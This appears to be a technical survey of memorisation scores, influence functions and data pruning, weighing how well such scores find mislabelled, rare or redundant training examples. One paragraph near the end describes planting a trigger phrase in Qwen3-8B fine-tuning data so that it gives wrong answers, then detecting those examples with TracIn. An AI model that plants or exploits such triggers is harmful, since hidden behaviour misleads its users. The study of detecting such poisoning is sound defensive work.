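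Some of that help comes from flaws in the datasets. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so the network had trained on nearly the same image as the test image. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same series. The pairs shown were taken at even intervals from a sorted list, not hand-picked.

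Highly memorised images are, on average, only slightly more valuable than random ones. Removing the 32% of ImageNet with the highest memorisation scores lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random 32%. The difference is small given that highly memorised images supposedly contain information that no others do, but it fits the theory that rare, useful examples get scores similar to those of useless errors.

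*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by arguing that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### Rare, difficult, ambiguous or wrong

Image classifiers usually fit almost all of their training images, so their accuracy on an image they were trained on is close to 1. An image's memorisation score is therefore roughly one minus the accuracy on that image of networks trained without it, so it measures how badly the rest of the data predict the label. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recomputed the scores on CIFAR-100 and argues that they directly measure generalisation. The scores did not correlate with how accurately a network learned random labels attached to the same images.

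Networks can fail to predict an example's label from the rest of the data for several reasons. Suppose there are four images of nines and fours, each of which 90% of networks get wrong unless they train on it. One is a nine in a rare style, another is a blurred digit in a common style, the third could be either digit, and the last is an ordinary four labelled "nine". All four have a memorisation score of about 0.9. The high-scoring examples Feldman and Zhang found in real datasets were a similar mixture.

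F-SI also accounts for the effect on the validation outputs, but this doesn't identify the cause either. Asking several people to relabel the image would help to expose errors and ambiguity. Collecting more images like it would also help. The score of a rare nine should fall once the network has other nines in that style, but extra fours with correct labels wouldn't make a four's wrong label predictable.

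A single average also doesn't show how widely an example's effects spread. Shifting one output out of 1,000 by 1 gives the same output change as shifting 100 of them by 0.1. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) applied influence functions to a CIFAR-10 network and found many examples with broad effects. It listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images, and the lists contained only 4,869 different images. The network gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of only 0.51, so many were probably outliers or errors. A high F-SI could come from such an outlier or from a rare image that greatly changes a few predictions.

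### Language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They trained 400 small language models on each of three datasets of about two million documents, giving each model a random quarter of the data. A document's score was the share of its tokens (words or pieces of words) that models trained on it predicted correctly, minus the share that the other models predicted correctly.

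Text with an unusual form scored highest, including tables, passages in several languages and a news report entirely in capitals (0.65). Reports of particular events came next. Notices about stock options, which differed only in the company and the figures, scored about 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to score lower (correlation −0.39).

The hardest texts also scored low, because the models couldn't predict them even after training on them. A low-scoring document may therefore be a typical one that the model would have predicted anyway, or a hard one from which it learned almost nothing.

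Zhang and colleagues found that a document's largest influence on any validation document tended to rise with its memorisation score, but dropped once the score passed 0.4. They suggest that many of the highest-scoring documents were low-quality text that didn't help predict other documents, or that the validation set contained nothing relevant to them. The strongest influences were between almost identical documents. The models were trained for 60 passes over their data and began to overfit after about five, so the memorisation scores are probably higher than they would be with the few passes usual for large models.

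Retraining still takes too much computation for large language models. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) tested a substitute that needs no retraining. It compares the probability of a passage's ending after its own beginning with the probability of the same ending after other beginnings. To check it, they retrained a small model without each of 50 passages in turn, and the substitute's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the retraining scores. On larger models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods had labelled as memorised were merely common text according to the substitute.

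A model can reproduce a text even when that text has a low score. For *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion weights on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some answers had four near-copies in the set, each with one token changed. These answers had an average self-influence of 0.50, against 1.41 for unique answers. Yet the model's own answers matched them about five times as closely as they matched the unique ones. Self-influence correctly measured the contribution of one record, but the model also learned the same text from the near-copies, so the score badly understated how well it knew the answer.

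High scorers aren't always difficult, either. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied networks that learn to rate chatbot answers from pairs in which a person preferred one answer. Pairs with a strong preference tended to score higher than close calls. Training on such a pair made the model much better at that pair, but a strong preference gave little help on pairs the model hadn't seen. Scores also varied with which chatbot had written the answers and, in another dataset, with when the researchers had recruited the person. The individual scores are noisy because only five models were trained without each pair, and the researchers say that these associations don't establish causes.

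### Networks trained without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network learns from images without labels, often by producing similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024) defined a memorisation score for these networks in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*. The score measures how much closer together the outputs for altered copies of an image are when the image was in the training set. Atypical images again scored high. Labelling errors can't explain this because there were no labels, so it is evidence that unusual content is enough to produce a high score. The highest-scoring images differed substantially from those memorised by networks trained with labels.

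Researchers disagree about whether such images help. Wang and colleagues found that memorisation improved performance on later tasks. Harilal, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *Where Did Your Model Learn That?*, found that removing the highest scorers improved later accuracy for networks trained without labels but lowered it for a network trained with labels. They used an influence function instead of retraining, so the two studies ranked images by different quantities. Many of their highest scorers had plain black or white backgrounds, and they suspect that the networks were grouping images by background instead of by object. For one training method, the five lowest-scoring car images all showed the same car.

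*Captured by Captions* (2025) found a similar mixture in CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. Wrongly captioned and atypical pairs had the highest scores, and memorisation could be reduced without lowering performance.

Harilal and colleagues also scored FairFace, a collection of face photographs designed to be balanced by race. Black and Middle Eastern faces were still over-represented among the 100 highest scorers. Most of the ten highest-scoring photographs were difficult, with faces turned to the side or poor lighting. A group can therefore score high without being under-sampled, so someone who finds that cats score high in a pet dataset would still have to count them to know whether they are rare.

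## Experiments with planted label errors and altered images

Nobody has a complete list of the wrong labels in an ordinary dataset, so experimenters plant errors. They change the labels of a known share of the training examples, score the training set and sort it from highest to lowest score. Then they check how close to the top the changed examples rank. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, changes 10% of the labels and ranks 5,000 examples.

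The usual summary of such a ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one about 0.5. For someone checking labels by hand, recall at a fixed budget matters more. This is the share of all errors that are in, say, the top 20% of the list. Precision is the share of checked examples that are mislabelled. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each position where an error appears.

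Suppose two of ten images are mislabelled, and they rank first and fourth by score. There are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one mislabelled and one clean image. The first mislabelled image scores higher than all eight clean images and the second scores higher than six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Checking the top two images finds one of the two errors, so recall and precision are both 50%. The average precision is the mean of 1/1 and 2/4, which is 0.75.

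### The 2021 tests

Harutyunyan and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the examples in three sets of 1,000 images: the fours and nines, the cats and dogs, and the cassava plants. They left the validation labels correct, although F-SI doesn't use them.

In all three sets, the mislabelled images scored much higher on average. The paper shows this with histograms in which the two groups separate, but gives no AUROC or recall. A higher average doesn't guarantee a high AUROC. If 10 of the 100 mislabelled images scored 100 and the other 90 scored 1, while every clean image scored 2, the mislabelled images would average 10.9 but the AUROC would be only 0.1. The histograms rule out anything so extreme, but we can't tell from them how many errors someone would find by checking the 100 highest-scoring images.

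The two factors in F-SI for a converged linearised network are how badly the rest of the data predict an example's label and how strongly that label affects the validation outputs. Only the first depends on what the label is. Suppose the other images lead the network to output 0.1 for an image of a four. The error is 0.1 with the correct label, 0, and 0.9 with the wrong label, 1, which makes the F-SI 81 times as large. A clean image with an error of 0.1 could still tie with the mislabelled one if its label affected the validation outputs nine times as strongly. In the three-point regression, the correctly labelled point C outranked the mislabelled point A for much the same reason.

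The same paper also tests images altered with the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the loss depends on the brightness of each pixel and shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The change is hard for a person to notice but can make a network misclassify the image. Harutyunyan and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on 1,000 images of cats and dogs, altered 10% of the images so that the fine-tuned network misclassified them, and replaced the originals with the altered versions. They then computed F-SI with a new copy of the pretrained network. The altered images scored higher on average, which the paper again shows only as a histogram.

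The altered images still have correct labels, but the network's features now suggest the wrong class, so the labels are hard to predict from the rest of the data. The scoring network started from the same pretrained weights as the network under attack. These images might affect a different pretrained network less.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) changed the brightness of some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images or added stripes to them. None of the four influence scores they tried could pick out these images. Such changes aren't designed to cause misclassification, so the network can probably still predict many of the labels.

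### Self-influence on CIFAR-10

In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) report the best AUROC for planted errors at a larger scale. They corrupted 5,000 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 and scored every image by self-influence. The AUROC was 0.970, the average precision was 0.796, and the top fifth of the ranking contained 94.1% of the errors. They did not compute the average output change, so these figures don't apply to F-SI.

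About 4,700 of the 10,000 images in the top fifth had wrong labels, so slightly more than half of the images checked would be correctly labelled. If only 1% of the labels were wrong and the score distributions for correctly and wrongly labelled images stayed the same, the AUROC would still be 0.970. But finding 94.1% of the 500 errors would mean checking about 6,300 images, more than nine in ten of which would be correctly labelled.

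The score is φᵀQ⁻¹φ, where φ is the gradient of the network's output for an example and Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training set, with some damping. This has the form of a leverage, which is odd because leverage in linear regression doesn't depend on labels. Li, Li and Chen explain the result by saying that mislabelled examples lie in sparse regions of the feature space, but that can't be true of the images alone. If the experimenters chose at random which labels to corrupt, as is usual, the mislabelled images are as typical as the rest, and a score that didn't depend on labels would get an AUROC of about 0.5. The gradients must therefore depend on the labels, perhaps because φ is the gradient of the output for the labelled class.

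In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, a 2026 comparison of specifications of influence, Li and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by two similarity measures that ignore the training labels, one of them a tangent kernel. With 20% of the labels wrong, the AUROCs for finding the wrong labels were 0.532 and 0.475, close to chance (0.5). A kernel is of little use for this task unless it is multiplied by the residuals.

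The 0.970 also came from a favourable setting. Li, Li and Chen used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer, which has 5,130 weights. Those are too few to memorise thousands of random errors, so most wrong labels would have kept a high loss. Sorting the images by loss might have worked about as well, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

These tests often fail to distinguish between attribution methods. *Integrated Influence* flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and all the methods reached similar AUROCs. Panda and colleagues mislabelled 20% of MNIST and found that their own score and TracIn had nearly the same recall. Their score did about 4% better than influence functions and 14% better than TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients.

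The choice of what to add up matters more. Myrtakis and colleagues computed TracIn influences once and combined them in several ways, on three image datasets and three tabular datasets. Self-influence was best at finding labels changed uniformly at random. The plain sum of an example's influences on the validation losses was worst, because positive and negative influences cancelled. The average absolute influence is the score most similar to F-SI in this comparison, since both average the size of an effect over the validation set. It avoids the cancellation but still did less well than self-influence on uniform errors. This is some evidence that an example's effect on itself is a better sign of a wrong label than its effect on other examples.

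Self-influence had a lower F1 score when errors were rarer, partly because F1 depended on the error rate in this test. The researchers flagged as many examples as they had corrupted, which makes F1 equal to precision. A random ranking then gets 0.3 when 30% of the labels are wrong and 0.01 when 1% are, so F1 can fall even if the ranking doesn't get worse.

### Cheaper ways to find wrong labels

Influence scores need to be compared with much simpler signals of label errors. The simplest is the training loss, since an example that the network still gets wrong late in training may have a wrong label. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes two other popular methods, area under the margin and confident learning. Area under the margin adds up an example's margin over the whole of training, where the margin is the network's raw score for the given label minus its highest raw score for any other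 class. Confident learning splits the data into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a network trained on the others. It uses these predictions to estimate how often examples of each class are given each label, and one version then flags the examples for which some other class gets a much higher probability than the given label.

Confident learning takes five training runs if the data are split into five parts. It measures how badly a model trained on the other data predicts a label, which is the first of the two factors in F-SI. If errors are random, the second factor (how far the label's effect reaches) is unrelated to whether the label is wrong, and multiplying by it may well make the ranking less accurate. This is some reason to expect F-SI to be no better than confident learning at finding label errors, though nobody seems to have compared them directly.

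*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest comparison. It tested ten methods, including self-influence, TracIn, training loss, area under the margin and confident learning, on 19 datasets of text and tables. The roughly three million models trained for the comparison were all linear models with kernels or boosted decision trees, so the results are only indirect evidence about deep networks.

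The experiments used two kinds of label error. In the uniform version, each example had a 30% chance of getting a random label, which in a two-class task is right half the time. In the other version, the labels came from imperfect rules of the sort companies write when hand-labelling would cost too much. Between 3% and 50% of these labels were wrong, depending on the dataset.

No method was clearly best. AGRA, which compares the direction of an example's gradient with the average gradient of a batch of other examples, was the most consistent on the rule-made errors, but its results overlapped heavily with those of the other methods. Neither self-influence nor TracIn consistently outperformed loss, margins or confident learning.

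George and colleagues mostly judged a method by the test loss of a model trained without the suspicious examples. By that measure, rule-made errors were harder to handle than uniform ones, and a method's results on the two kinds of error showed no clear correlation. Most studies plant uniform errors because they are easy to create, but this result suggests that success on uniform errors is a poor guide to how well a method handles the errors in real datasets.

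### Errors that hide one another, and rare examples that look wrong

A simple example shows why systematic errors are harder to detect. Take 100 images of the same kind, whose labels should all be 1, and suppose the model's output for them is the average of their labels. Let m of the labels be 0. The average of the other 99 labels differs from a wrong label by (100 − m)/99 and from a correct one by m/99. Removing an image shifts the output in proportion to this difference, so a wrong label's output change, measured as the squared shift, is ((100 − m)/m)² times that of a correct one. With 10 wrong labels the ratio is 81, and with 30 it is about 5. At 50 the two are equal, and beyond that the correct labels score higher.

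If 10% of a dataset's labels are wrong at random, a large majority of the labels for almost every kind of image are still correct. The overall error rate can also be 10% when one annotator labels every sleeping cat a dog, but then all the sleeping cats have the same wrong label, so removing any one of them changes the network's outputs very little.

Myrtakis and colleagues saw something like this when they mislabelled examples from only one class. The F1 score of self-influence fell substantially, especially for networks trained from scratch. But the data also contained fewer errors in total, which lowers F1 anyway, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grouping the errors.

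In another test, the researchers added images from one class of FashionMNIST to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets and gave them all one label picked at random from the existing classes. The network learned to give the added images that label with 100% accuracy, and none of the influence scores could separate them from the ordinary images. Once the network has learned the group, it can easily predict each added image's label from the others.

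Rare examples score high even when their labels are right. George and colleagues found that most detectors remove proportionally more of the minority class, which leaves the dataset less balanced. Filtering each class separately, which should prevent this, made little difference to the final model on most of their datasets.

Sometimes the data can't show whether a label is wrong. If a region of the input space contains three examples with two different labels, one label may be an error, the region may lie on the boundary between two classes, or both labels may be legitimate. George and colleagues give the case of an input that belongs to one class 99% of the time and to another 1%. Any detector will flag an example with the rarer label, even though that label isn't exactly a mistake.

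The method that adds up margins includes a way to choose how far down the list to check. One assigns a random subset of the training examples to an invented extra class and looks at their scores. These labels are certainly wrong, so their scores show roughly where wrong labels fall on the list. This needs no clean data, but it assumes that real errors get scores like those of the invented ones, which is probably untrue of systematic errors.

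### Signed scores and the clean labels they need

Unlike F-SI and self-influence, an example's signed influence on the validation loss can in principle distinguish a harmful label from a rare useful one, but only if the validation labels are correct.

In the three-point regression with A mislabelled as −1, deleting A lowered the validation error from 0.94 to 0.4. If input 1 is also mislabelled as −1 in the validation set, deleting A raises the error from 3.6 to 4.0, so the wrong label appears to help. F-SI gives A the same score in both cases. When George and colleagues used validation data with the same errors as the training data to decide how many examples to discard, they usually ended up discarding none. With clean validation data, filtering generally improved the final model, though they point out that one could also just train on the clean data.

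Li and colleagues tested signed scores on CIFAR-10 under favourable conditions. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 images and set aside 5,000 others with verified labels, 500 per class, as a trusted set. Each training image's score estimated how much it harmed the network's behaviour on the trusted set, measured by the loss, the logit of the correct class or the hard margin. The table gives the results with 20% of the training labels wrong. A random ranking would get about 0.5 in the first column of figures and 0.2 in the other two.

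| Method | Behaviour measured | AUROC | Average precision | Precision in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Loss | 0.501 | 0.349 | 0.537 |
| TracIn | Logit | 0.716 | 0.602 | 0.831 |
| TracIn | Hard margin | 0.604 | 0.468 | 0.704 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | Loss | 0.759 | 0.535 | 0.651 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | Logit | 0.642 | 0.421 | 0.492 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | Hard margin | 0.742 | 0.587 | 0.781 |

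In the first row, TracIn with the loss is no better than chance by AUROC, yet more than half of its top 10% are errors. These make up about 27% of all the errors, and the others must mostly rank below the clean images for the AUROC to be 0.5. Mislabelled images tend to have large gradients, and a signed score can probably put them at either end of the list. A ranking can therefore be quite useful at the top even when a single summary figure doesn't show it.

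These AUROCs are well below the 0.970 for self-influence, even with 5,000 trusted labels. The comparison isn't fair, because here the whole network could fit the errors and there were twice as many of them. But results were similar with human labelling errors. Ye, Wu and colleagues tested networks that had converged on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with noisy labels from human annotators. On the noisiest set of labels, signed influence functions had an AUROC of 0.657. Using the network from the best point in training raised this to 0.790, although someone without the true labels wouldn't know which point that was.

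Their own score, which drops the sign and uses a network tuned further on clean validation data, reached 0.965. They also tried a hybrid very close to F-SI. The hybrid puts the ordinary influence-function estimate of the weight change into the quadratic term, with the curvature of the validation loss in place of F. It scored 0.959, with an average precision of 0.914. This result is probably the best evidence that a score like F-SI can find real labelling errors in a dataset of ordinary size.

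It is unclear how much of this result is due to the score. A network tuned on clean labels will predict different labels for many of the mislabelled examples, so its plain loss on the training examples might also find them, but the paper doesn't include that loss in its comparison. The signed term reached only 0.415 with the same tuned network, as expected when the validation gradient is close to zero.

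Signed scores are more useful when someone already knows which mistakes the model makes. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) averages each training example's influence over only the test images that the network misclassifies. On MNIST and on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the examples with flipped labels tended to raise the loss on those images. If the test labels were wrong, correctly labelled training examples would appear to be mislabelled.

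Li and colleagues extended this to planted errors that reinforce one another. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on 5,000 science questions. Of these, 500 paired a code phrase in one context with a wrong answer, and another 500 paired the same phrase in a different context with the right answer. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of new questions that had the phrase in the first context.

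Ranking the examples by gradient size, a crude form of self-influence, found the bad ones with an average precision of 0.115, barely above the roughly 0.1 expected by chance. TracIn reached 0.872 when it measured each example's effect on the logit of the planted answer, and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless examples that contained the phrase. Removing the top 10% of its list and retraining cut the planted answers to about 5%. These results required test questions that had the phrase in the right context. With three other choices of question and target answer, no measure of behaviour gave an average precision above 0.309.

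## Experiments that remove the lowest-scoring examples

Experimenters can test whether low-scoring examples are redundant by deleting them and training a network from scratch on the rest. They repeat this with larger and larger shares of the training set removed, and plot test accuracy against the share removed. If the score is good, accuracy stays flat until a large share is gone, then falls.

A flat accuracy curve shows little about a score unless it is compared with the curve for random removal. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tested two popular scores. Forgetting counts how often a network classifies an example correctly during training and then gets it wrong later. EL2N is the size of the network's error on an example early in training, much like the residual used in F-SI. With these scores they could remove about 90% of 55,000 MNIST images, or 40% of 45,000 CIFAR-10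 images, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Removing the same number of images at random gave accuracy only about two percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, and the difference was smaller on MNIST.

In *Dataset Pruning* (Yang, 2023), an influence-based method removed 40% of CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. This small drop may not show that the method chose the right examples, because random removal can also have little effect. In *Distill on a Diet*, accuracy was only 1.7 points lower after removing a random 50% of CIFAR-10 than after removing a random 10%.

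### Four ways to shorten a training set

Harutyunyan and colleagues ran the test on the fours and nines with the one-hidden-layer network, using F-SI as the score. They compared four procedures:

- score the images once and remove the lowest-scoring ones
- remove the lowest-scoring 5%, score the remaining images again, and repeat
- score the images once and remove the highest-scoring ones
- remove images at random

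Removing the lowest-scoring images had little effect on test accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring ones reduced it the most. Rescoring the remaining images after each 5% was removed greatly improved accuracy once many images were gone. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't list them, so the exact margin over random removal is not available.

Beyond 80% the order reversed, and a network trained on only the highest-scoring images did worse than one trained on the same number of the lowest-scoring images. According to the paper's discussion, removing many typical examples was also worse than removing the same number at random.

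An invented example accounts for all of this. Take 100 nines, 90 in a common style and 10 in a rare one, and suppose the validation set has the same proportions. As in the earlier model of rare groups, the network learns one number for each style. With equal residuals, the output change from removing one of the k images in a style is proportional to 0.9/(k − 1)² for a common nine and 0.1/(k − 1)² for a rare one. At the start, a rare nine scores about 11 times as high as a common one. Now remove 90 of the 100 images:

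| Procedure | Common nines left | Rare nines left |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest first, scored once | 0 | 10 |
| Lowest first, scored again after each removal | 7 | 3 |
| Highest first, scored once | 10 | 0 |
| Random, on average | 9 | 1 |

If the examples are scored only once, every common nine ranks below every rare one, so removing the lowest scorers removes all 90 common nines. The network then trains without the style that makes up 90% of the validation set. Removing the highest scorers first loses only the rare style, which makes up 10%. Scoring again between removals keeps both styles in the dataset, because the score of each remaining common nine rises as others are removed. Once 28 common nines are left, the two styles have equal scores, and examples of both are removed from then on.

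Rescoring the remaining images takes fairly little computation with the linearised network, because their kernel entries don't change and one only has to delete the rows and columns of the removed images. Removing 80% of 1,000 images in steps of 50 takes 16 rounds of scoring. Given the kernel, each round takes time proportional to the cube of the number of images left, so all 16 rounds together take only about 5.5 times as long as the first.

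Harutyunyan and colleagues also used the scores from the one-hidden-layer network to choose images for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. The curves were almost identical to the originals. The two networks were very similar, and pruning only requires the scores to put roughly the right images in the bottom part of the list. The result is therefore compatible with the cats-and-dogs task, where F-SI scores varied a lot with the random starting weights.

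### Why the highest scorers make a poor training set

Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute the reversal to which images remain after heavy pruning. Removing the lowest-scoring images discards mostly typical ones and keeps the highest-scoring ones, some of which are outliers. A network trained on few images does better with typical ones.

A statistical argument leads to the same conclusion. In *Dataset Pruning from First Principles*, Schuller and Ganacim (2026) call a selection method unbiased if an average over the chosen subset equals, in expectation, the average over the full dataset. Random selection is unbiased, so the training loss on a random subset is an unbiased estimate of the loss on all the data. A network trained on only the highest scorers minimises the loss for a different mixture of examples. Light pruning changes the mixture slightly, but heavy pruning can replace it altogether,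 as with the 10 rare nines.

Freese and Theunissen found the same reversal as with F-SI when they used two other scores, forgetting and EL2N, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset. When they removed nearly all the examples, keeping those scored as least important worked better than keeping those scored as most important, but removing examples at random worked better than either. They conclude that a very small training set needs a mixture of easy and hard examples.

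Removing the lowest-scoring examples can severely reduce accuracy. *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared 11 selection methods in 1,674 training runs. When EL2N scores came from networks trained for a single pass over the data, a network trained on the highest-scoring 5% of CIFAR-10 reached 15.0% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 55.5% for the worst of 30 random subsets of the same size. Computing the scores after 20 passes helped, but EL2N was still at least 26 points below random selection.

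Removing the lowest-scoring examples does more harm when some labels are wrong. When Freese and Theunissen changed 30% of the training labels at random, accuracy collapsed as they removed low-scoring examples, because the mislabelled examples mostly had high scores and stayed in the data. When they removed the highest-scoring examples first, accuracy initially rose. With EL2N on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this worked about as well as an ideal order that removes every mislabelled example before any correctly labelled one. F-SI also gives mislabelled examples high scores, so removing the examples with the lowest F-SI scores from a dataset with wrong labels is likely to cause the same problem.

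### Moving one sample out

In Tan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Data Pruning via Moving-one-Sample-out*, leave-one-out removal became the basis of a pruning method for much larger datasets. Their score for an example z is

M(z) = L(S₋z, w₋z) − L(S₋z, w)

where S₋z is the training set without z, L is the average loss, and w₋z and w are the best weights for the training set without z and with it. It measures how much the loss on the other training examples rises when z is missing. Tan and colleagues expect a positive score for a representative example, a score near zero for an unrepresentative one and a negative score for a harmful one, such as a mislabelled image. They remove the lowest scorers. Unlike F-SI, the score has a sign, depends on the labels of the examples on which it compares the networks, and doesn't use a validation set.

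Taken literally, the definition can't give a positive score. The weights w₋z minimise the loss on S₋z, so the first term is never larger than the second. In the three-point regression, with squared error as the loss, M is −0.044 for A and −0.444 for C. Removing the lowest-scoring points first would therefore delete C first, although it is the only point of its kind.

The method works differently in practice because it uses an approximation. Tan and colleagues put the cost of exact scores for ImageNet at more than 45 years on one V100 graphics processor. Even that looks far too low, since it allows only about 18 minutes for each of 1.28 million training runs. They replace retraining with

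M(z) ≈ average over steps t of (T/N) ηₜ ∇L(S₋z, wₜ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z, wₜ)

where T is the number of training steps, N is the number of examples, ηₜ is the learning rate and ℓ is the loss on one example. The inner product is positive when a gradient step on z would also lower the loss on the other examples. This is close to TracIn, with the rest of the training set in place of a test input.

Early in training, most examples pull the weights in similar directions, so the product of an example z's gradient and the combined gradient of the others is often positive. At a minimum of the training loss, all the gradients add up to zero, so the combined gradient of the others is exactly opposite to z's, and the product is negative unless z's gradient is zero. The positive scores therefore come from earlier in training. Tan and colleagues train the scoring network for only 50 passes and average over ten randomly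 chosen points in training. Using only the last pass gave worse subsets.

The approximate score is high for examples that agree with the rest of the data. One of 100 near-identical nines gets a high score because the other 99 pull the weights in the same direction, whereas its F-SI is close to zero. A mislabelled nine pulls against the others, so it gets a low score and is removed early. Although both methods start from leave-one-out removal, they can keep opposite kinds of examples from the same dataset.

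Tan and colleagues tested moving-one-sample-out on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 small photographs in 200 classes) and ImageNet. On the first two, it clearly beat the best earlier method at high pruning rates such as 70% and 80%. At those rates, some of the other methods, including EL2N on CIFAR-100, did worse than random selection. This would be expected if typical examples matter most in a small training set. With 20% of the labels replaced at random, moving-one-sample-out scored within a point of the best method, Herding, which chooses examples whose average features match those of the whole dataset. Subsets chosen with a ResNet-50 also worked well for two other architectures.

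When Tan and colleagues removed 20% of the data, they got an accuracy of 74.35% by scoring all the images together and 75.76% by splitting the dataset into five parts and scoring each part separately. They suggest that splitting helps because the effect of one image is easier to measure among fewer others.

### Influence scores on larger datasets

More recent experiments have used influence scores on much larger datasets, but none of those described here ranks examples by average output change.

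*Distill on a Diet* prunes data for knowledge distillation, in which a small network, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. It scores each example by its second-order validation influence, computed from the teacher. It then sorts the examples by score and draws a random subset, rather than simply deleting one end of the list. Each example's chance of being drawn depends on its position, and two adjustable numbers control whether the draw favours the top, the middle or the bottom. To set these numbers, the method repeatedly draws a subset, trains a single layer on the teacher's features, and checks the validation loss.

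In *Investigating Data Pruning for Pretraining Biological Foundation Models at Scale*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pruned the data for two models that learn from unlabelled biological sequences, RNA-FM for RNA and ESM-C for proteins. They scored the sequences using a form of self-influence, cut 23 million RNA sequences and 4.5 million protein sequences to 200,000 each, and trained new models on these. One version of the method keeps the highest-scoring sequences. The other discards the top 5%, divides the remaining range of scores into 50 bands, and draws about equally from each.

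The table compares the chosen subsets with random ones of the same size. The figures from *Distill on a Diet* are for training without a teacher, and those from Wu and colleagues are for the version with bands.

| Study | Task | Removed | Chosen subset | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distill on a Diet* | CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 30% | 95.21 | 94.42 |
| *Distill on a Diet* | CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | 90% | 85.45 | 80.17 |
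| *Distill on a Diet* | CIFAR-100, accuracy (%) | 30% | 77.51 | 74.93 |
| *Distill on a Diet* | CIFAR-100, accuracy (%) | 90% | 55.78 | 44.58 |
| Wu and colleagues | Type of RNA, accuracy (%) | 99% | 82.88 | 82.15 |
| Wu and colleagues | Gene-editing efficiency, rank correlation (%) | 99% | 32.90 | 26.67 |
| Wu and colleagues | RNA–protein binding, accuracy (%) | 99% | 69.46 | 69.65 |
| Wu and colleagues | Protein location, accuracy (%) | 96% | 79.25 | 73.64 |

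The margins on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 grow as the subsets shrink, the opposite of what happened when experimenters kept only the top-scoring examples. The difference probably comes from how the method uses the scores. *Distill on a Diet* also combined the same influence scores with a rule that keeps one continuous stretch of the ranking. In distillation on CIFAR-10 with 70% of the examples removed, that rule reached 89.80% accuracy, compared with 93.90% for the adjustable draw.

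On the RNA tasks, training on bands gave better predictions of what an RNA molecule does, while training on the highest-scoring sequences gave better results on most measures of its structure. For RNA–protein binding, the highest-scoring sequences gave 71.25%, compared with 69.65% for random sequences.

Wu and colleagues averaged over three runs of the final tuning for each task, but fixed the random seed when they chose the sequences. A gap of less than a point, as in the RNA-type task, could easily depend on which random subset they drew. They also report that their highest-scoring subset beat the original RNA-FM at predicting contacts within a molecule (94.36% against 93.93% on one measure). But the random subset scored 94.18%, so most of that gain did not depend on the scores.

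Models trained on either subset of 200,000 protein sequences outperformed a model trained on two million random sequences on all three protein tasks. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence of substantial redundancy in the data. This doesn't show that most of the data is dispensable. The original RNA-FM, trained on all 23 million sequences, identified the type of RNA with 91.93% accuracy, nine points higher than the model trained on the best subset, though it also trained for far longer.

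### The cost of scoring and the training it saves

Suppose that scoring and selection cost c, that one training run costs T on all the data and T′ on the subset, and that someone plans K runs. Selection saves computation if

c + K T′ < K T

or in other words if K is larger than c / (T − T′). But random selection has the same T′ and almost no c, so it always costs less. The scores have to repay their cost through higher accuracy.

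In a rough example using moving-one-sample-out on CIFAR-100, full training takes 200 passes over the data. Training the scoring network takes 50, and if each of the ten sampled moments needs about two more, scoring takes about 70. The table gives total computation in passes over the full dataset, assuming that training time falls in proportion to the data removed.

| Removed | Runs | All data | Scored subset | Random subset |
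|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 200 | 230 | 160 |
| 20% | 10 | 2,000 | 1,670 | 1,600 |
| 80% | 1 | 200 | 110 | 40 |
| 80% | 10 | 2,000 | 470 | 400 |

For a single training run with 20% of the examples removed, scoring takes more compute than it saves. Over ten runs, scoring the examples and training on the selected subset takes hardly more compute than training on a random subset, so even a small gain in accuracy could justify the scoring.

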